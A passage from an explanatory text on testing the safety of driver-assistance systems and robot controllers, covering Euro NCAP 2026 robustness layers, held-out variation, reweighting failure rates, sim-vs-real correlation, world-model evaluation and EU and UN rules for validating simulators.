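Most of the layers concern perception, meaning what the car's sensors can detect, and Euro NCAP does not routinely test these on the track. By the published weights, the layers it can draw for a routine track test account for only about 1.6 of the 6 robustness points. The other points depend on data from the manufacturer's own driving on real roads. These data must show that the system still works in conditions such as rain or low sun, though some loss of performance is acceptable.

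Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect. They call the arrangement transitional because physical tests cannot yet assess some of these conditions reliably and on a large scale. Zeekr, a Chinese manufacturer, says it submitted more than 70 technical reports to show that one car's safety performance was consistent. This much evidence can be informative, but the manufacturer still chooses which roads to drive and has an interest in the result.

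Some tests with wider ranges also rely on the manufacturer. Laboratories do not routinely run the braking-car test above 100 kilometres per hour, for safety reasons and because of the limits of the moving targets. This excludes three of the test's eleven speeds. They do not routinely run the head-on collision tests at all. The manufacturer has to support its claims for a random selection of these cases with simulations or its own track tests, but Euro NCAP can still test any of them itself.

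The research found that the target's speed, direction and starting position caused problems most often, and all three are among the layers tested on the track. But roadside clutter, which badly affected some of the four cars, is usually assessed using the manufacturer's evidence. A rating could therefore miss the kind of weakness that tests with traffic cones revealed.

### Keeping variation repeatable

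Euro NCAP controls test conditions so that differences in score reflect differences in the cars' performance. In most tests, a robot keeps the car within 5 centimetres of its path during the approach. The track must be dry, and ordinary tests allow no unrelated objects within 5 metres of the path. These controls make comparisons fair but remove much of the variation that real drivers meet.

When Euro NCAP adds clutter or changes an obstruction on the track, it draws the arrangement at random from a published list. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (Euro NCAP, 2026) gives nine clutter arrangements for a pedestrian crossing from the near side, including a parked SUV, two bicycles, a row of bollards and a rubbish bin. It also gives exact measurements. A lamp post, for example, is 23 centimetres thick and stands 2.5 metres from the centre line of the car's path. Any laboratory can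 therefore reproduce the arrangements, but a manufacturer can also practise with all nine. Tuning a system to nine arrangements is harder than tuning it to one empty road, but much easier than preparing it for every street.

The driver-input layer allows more natural variation. In a straight-line test, a person takes over the steering four seconds before the expected impact and tries to drive steadily without reacting to the target, looking at a phone or the car's screen if necessary. The point of impact varies a little from run to run, so the laboratory compares the result with the nearest cell in the standard range.

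The researchers also limited the variation so that the tests remained realistic emergencies. In tests where the car drifts toward oncoming traffic, changing the point of impact could force the car to detect the other vehicle much earlier. They chose limits that kept the time to collision below three seconds when the car crossed the lane marking, to avoid rewarding cars for intervening too early.

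### The cost of more conditions

AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,200 variations in the driver-assistance tests, up from about 600 in the previous version. According to the company, manufacturers now struggle to find enough track time and engineers, and a scenario that once took a handful of runs can take dozens. AB Dynamics sells test equipment, so it benefits if manufacturers think they need more, but the growth of the braking-car grid supports its general point.

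Much of this work falls on manufacturers. The laboratory normally runs five cells of the braking-car grid, but the manufacturer must be ready for a test of any cell it has claimed. Simulation can reduce the work, but engineers still need track tests to show that the simulator predicts the car's behaviour correctly.

### The first ratings

Euro NCAP published its first ratings under the new rules in July 2026. The BMW iX3 scored 83 per cent for crash avoidance and the Zeekr 7GT 89 per cent, and both received five stars (Euro NCAP, *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). Ratings for four more cars followed in September. The CUPRA Raval scored 66 per cent with standard equipment and 77 per cent with an optional safety pack, and the other three scored between 72 and 77 per cent (Euro NCAP, 2026).

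Gemelli (2026), in *Nouveaux tests Euro NCAP 2026*, reports that nine of the ten cars in the November round received five stars and the Nissan Leaf received four. The nine scored between 71 per cent (the Kia Seltos and two other models) and 87 per cent (the Mercedes GLE) for crash avoidance, according to 24 Chasa's *9 коли са отличници в последните краш тестове*. Across the three rounds, 14 of 16 cars earned five stars with standard equipment.

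These percentages combine all the crash-avoidance tests, and the announcements include no separate scores for the robustness layers, so they do not show how well the cars handled the added disturbances or whether manufacturers have stopped tuning cars to the test. That would require testing older and newer cars under the same unfamiliar variations. The early ratings may also be relatively lenient, because Gemelli reports a two-year transition period for manufacturers to adapt their designs.

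The Geely E2 received five stars even though Euro NCAP described its emergency braking as "inconsistent", with good results in some scenarios and significant losses in others. The inconsistency was between scenarios, so the car was not necessarily sensitive to small changes within one. Palao and colleagues accept that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating, because robustness layers account for about 10 per cent of the points.

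### Plans for 2029

Euro NCAP chose to introduce the changes in stages so that laboratories could keep the tests repeatable and manufacturers could plan for the extra work. It expects to give robustness more weight in later versions and plans to add robustness layers to the low-speed tests in 2029. It also wants to rely less on data from manufacturers.

Palao and colleagues want Euro NCAP to rely even less on isolated test points from 2029. A manufacturer would declare the whole range of speeds, impact locations and angles in which its system works, and Euro NCAP would assess the car across many combinations of these, with changes in lighting or weather added. They expect this to need more simulation as well as tests on real roads. One reason is that future cars may contain AI that responds differently to the same situation or changes after a software update, which would make a few fixed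 tests even less informative.

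## What a passed randomized test shows

If a delivery robot's controller completes 300 random trials without a failure, the upper bound of about 1 per cent on its failure probability applies only to the tested version of the controller, in the same simulator, on trials drawn from the same distribution. Retraining the network, updating the simulator or changing the mix of weather would require a new test. The 300 trials cannot show how far the result applies to the real robot, which requires other evidence.

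The distribution can also be much narrower than the number of trials suggests. In the racing game that Sakano and colleagues used, the empty track and the conditions stayed the same in all 100 runs, and only the controller's own random choices varied. Good results in every run would be little evidence about how the controller performs on a second track. They point out that their method assesses only the behaviour that the chosen sampling produces.

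### Held-out variation

If the same randomizer generates both the training and the test domains, a pass mainly shows that the controller fits that randomizer. To learn more, the tester can reserve some variation for testing.

The machine from the earlier examples, x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), shows how much the choice matters. If training draws the strength b uniformly from 0.5 to 1, the gain with the lowest average loss is about 1.29. This gain keeps the machine stable for any b below 1.55, but only below 0.78 if there is a one-step delay.

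| Held out of training | Test conditions | Unstable draws |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | New values of b from 0.5 to 1 | 0% |
| Range | b from 1 to 1.75 | 27% |
| Kind of disturbance | b from 0.5 to 1, with a one-step delay | 45% |

Testing on new seeds shows whether a controller has memorized its training domains, as in CoinRun. The test shows much less when training draws a new domain for every episode, because there is no fixed set to memorize. It also cannot expose an error that every domain shares, such as the movement rule that let players surf on boxes.

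Testing on a held-out range shows how quickly performance drops beyond the training limits. The result matters most if the real machine could plausibly fall outside those limits, so an engineer who is sure that b never exceeds 1.2 can ignore the 27 per cent.

Testing with a new kind of disturbance shows whether the controller depends on something that training never varied. This test is the closest to deployment, since a real machine nearly always has some effect that nobody thought to simulate. But a controller that copes with one new disturbance may fail on another. The new disturbance also has to be truly different from those in training. For example, random pushes in training and an extra load in testing both act as forces on the body, so a pass would show less than it seems to.

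Held-out variation no longer tests how a controller handles unfamiliar conditions once the team trains on it, as happened with the rough terrain in *HuMBLE*. But holding a disturbance out may leave the controller less robust than if it had trained on it. One compromise is to train several controllers, leaving out a different disturbance each time, and then train the final controller on all the disturbances. The tests then measure how well the training method prepares controllers for unfamiliar disturbances, but they do not directly test the deployed controller.

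### Reweighting a failure count

A test can cover all the right conditions but weight them wrongly. In the hypothetical test below, the delivery robot ran 10,000 times, with weather sampled to match city A's.

| Weather | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Share of weather in city A | Share of weather in city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Light rain | 800 | 8 | 1% | 8% | 25% |
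| Heavy rain | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2% | 15% |

The robot failed 37 times, so its estimated failure probability in city A is 0.37 per cent. For city B, the tester keeps the three failure rates and changes only their weights:

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% = 1.81%

This is almost five times as high. If the limit were 1 per cent, the same 37 failures would mean a pass in city A and a fail in city B.

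The estimate for city B is also less certain, because there were only 200 heavy-rain trials and each now counts 7.5 times as much as before. The standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.33 percentage points, about what 1,600 new trials with city B's weather would give. A tester who expects to use the results in several cities should therefore run extra trials in heavy rain and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

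Reweighting requires a record of the weather in each trial. It also assumes that the failure rate within each type of weather is the same in both cities, which would be wrong if heavy rain in city B usually fell at night. Reweighting cannot show how the robot would handle conditions in city B that were missing from these 10,000 trials, such as snow.

### The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient

Even with the right weights, the simulator may leave out the effect that matters most. For example, the real Laikago robot carried far less when pacing than the simulated one did. Researchers run the same controllers in simulation and in the real world to find out how well simulated results predict real ones.

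Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested controllers for a small wheeled robot in a real room and in simulation. They placed cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three arrangements, and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera to make a copy in Habitat, a navigation simulator. Nine neural-network controllers, which differed in their sensors and training settings, each drove five routes per arrangement, with three attempts per route. This made 405 runs in the room and 405 in the copy.

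If sᵢ is the result of controller i in simulation and rᵢ its result in reality, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between them:

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the nine controllers. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Kadian and colleagues calculated the correlation for the success rate and for SPL, a score that also rewards short paths.

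| | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of controllers in the wrong order by SPL (out of 36) | 9 | 5 |

The original settings were close to those of a 2019 public competition. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real one stopped. The controllers had learned to cut corners by sliding, and the simulator scored some of their paths as shorter than the shortest possible route.

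The team then tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. Correlation was highest with both sliding and noise switched off. Disabling sliding has a clear physical justification, so the improvement should carry over to other controllers. It is less plausible that a real robot moves without noise, and Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was wrong.

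The tuned figures are probably too high, because the team used the same nine controllers to choose the best of 22 settings and to measure the correlation. This is the same kind of bias as scoring a controller on its own training domains. Even without the search, a correlation of 0.844 from only nine points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. New controllers in a different room would have been a fairer test.

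*MolmoSpaces* (2026), a more recent benchmark with far more real data, compares its simulated results for robot arms with results from 752 real attempts to pick up objects and reports a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

### Correct rankings and wrong failure rates

Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator does not have to copy reality perfectly, as long as the controller that does better in simulation also does better in reality. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between controllers, but not for deciding whether one is safe enough to use.

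Suppose three controllers fail in 1, 2 and 4 per cent of real runs, but in only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real failure rates is exactly 1, yet every simulated rate is a tenth of the real one. If the highest acceptable failure rate were 0.5 per cent, all three would pass in simulation and fail in reality. Multiplying every simulated result by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the correlation.

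In a milder example from the room experiment, one controller had an SPL of 0.58 on the real robot, 0.80 in the original simulator and 0.44 in the tuned one. Tuning raised the correlation between simulated and real scores across controllers, but for this controller it replaced an overestimate with an underestimate.

### Testing in learned world models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested robot controllers in *world models*, neural networks that generate video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action. This means nobody has to model every object and its physics by hand. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google's Veo video model into a world model for a two-armed robot. The team ran eight controllers in the world model and on the real robot, using 80 matching combinations of scene and instruction,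 and people judged whether each eight-second run succeeded. The world model ranked the controllers accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

The team also tested five of the controllers with held-out kinds of variation. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, an unfamiliar soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest controller, the world model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce performance most, followed by new backgrounds and then extra toys. The videos showed a possible reason: when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

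The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, but there were only four conditions. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least this high about 7 per cent of the time.

The team measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). If a simulator puts two controllers in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV takes the largest violation for each controller and averages these. For example, if two controllers really succeed 60 and 70 per cent of the time and the simulator reverses their order, MMRV is 0.10. If the order is right, MMRV is zero, no matter how inaccurate the predicted success rates are.

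*PrimeSim* (2026) shows how large the errors in those rates can be. Its authors ran eight controllers in an existing world model and in the conventional LIBERO simulator, which served as the reference in place of a real robot. The correlation was 0.91, but the results for the three best controllers were poor:

| Failure rate in LIBERO | Failure rate in the world model |
|---|---|
| 21.0% | 33.0% |
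| 18.0% | 30.7% |
| 15.0% | 33.3% |

The world model more than doubled the failure rate of the best controller and made it look like the worst of the three. The paper's own world model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and by at most 7.

Other world models make controllers look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared baseline world models with a conventional simulator and found that they showed some failed grasps as successful. Their predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.92 points, compared with 7.08 for the paper's new model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with a real robot and found that both made the tasks easier than they were in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates but finds that imagined successes can cause large errors.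 Since the errors go in both directions, no single correction would work for every world model.

The results also depend on which world model the tester uses and how it runs. *BWM* (2026) lists benchmark results for six world models tested with the same five controllers. Their results' correlations with those from a conventional simulator range from 0.483 to 0.986. Many world models create each image by removing noise in several steps, and using fewer steps makes them faster. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the controller Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some models limited to two steps, but below it on a real robot.

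The best agreement with real-robot results comes from an easier kind of test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six controllers over 90 sessions each. But its world model was given each controller's sequence of actions and only had to predict their outcome. Because the test was not closed-loop, errors in the generated images could not affect the controller's later actions.

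*GigaWorld-1* (2026) states that a world model used for testing should preserve controllers' real-world ranking, success rates and "risk profile". There is much less evidence on rare failures than on rankings. The eight controllers in *PrimeSim* failed in 15 to 71 per cent of runs, and agreement at such high rates does not show that a model would predict a failure rate of 0.1 per cent correctly. Confirming such a low rate would take about 3,000 real runs without a failure, and *PlayWorld* used 20 per controller.

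Some of the error in a fitted simulator comes from having too little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits several simulators to random resamples of the same data and averages a candidate algorithm's results over all of them. In their experiments, this led to better choices between learning algorithms than using a single fitted simulator. A tester could use the same method to see how much a failure rate varies between plausible simulators. But Guo and colleagues assume that the simulators can represent the real environment. If all of them leave out the same delay, their results may be similar and still be wrong.

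### Rules for validating simulators

European law on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to justify their use of simulation. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of automated driving systems. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests has to

- state what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are,
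- compare its results with real measurements, in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the system's intended operating conditions,
- find out which parameters affect the results most, and calibrate those with particular care,
- estimate how uncertain the results are, and add safety margins where necessary, and
- keep every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, and be able to repeat random runs exactly.

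Suppose a car has to stay at least 1.5 metres from cyclists, and the simulator can overestimate distances by up to 0.3 metres. With a suitable safety margin, the test would require at least 1.8 metres in simulation.

The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and real results. The manufacturer must define a threshold, show that the simulator meets it and explain why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. This is sensible in principle, since a simulator for parking needs different accuracy from one for motorway driving, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the manufacturer and of the authority that reviews the documents. The authority may run physical tests to check the simulator but does not have to.

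After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on how the system performs on the road and show that its performance is consistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale. This checks the simulator as well as the car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a March amendment, added requirements for automated parking but did not change the rules on simulators.

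On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). An amendment in the text put to the vote requires them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An official told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

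### Conditions too dangerous or rare to stage

Despite these problems, many tests are practical only in simulation. The 405 real runs by Kadian and colleagues took 40.5 hours, with a person watching for safety, while the simulated runs took less than a minute in total. At six minutes per real run, the 18,445 trials in the earlier Hoeffding example would take 77 days of continuous driving. Crashes as rare as those that Feng and colleagues simulated would take far too long to observe on a test track.

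Some tests could injure someone if run on a real robot, so the Gemini Robotics Team used its world model to look for unsafe behaviour around people and fragile objects. It used a language model to help select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when there are several bottles on the table and one is unsafe. The team left out obviously dangerous instructions because a filter could reject those without running the controller.

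In one generated video, a robot told "Quick, grab the red block!" touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The robot behaved the same way when the researchers then staged both scenes with real props.

Engineers can use a few careful hardware trials to confirm a specific failure found by a deliberate search like this, although the search does not measure a failure rate. Confirming a low simulated failure rate takes far more trials, since the real failures could be in any of the conditions that the controller passed in simulation.
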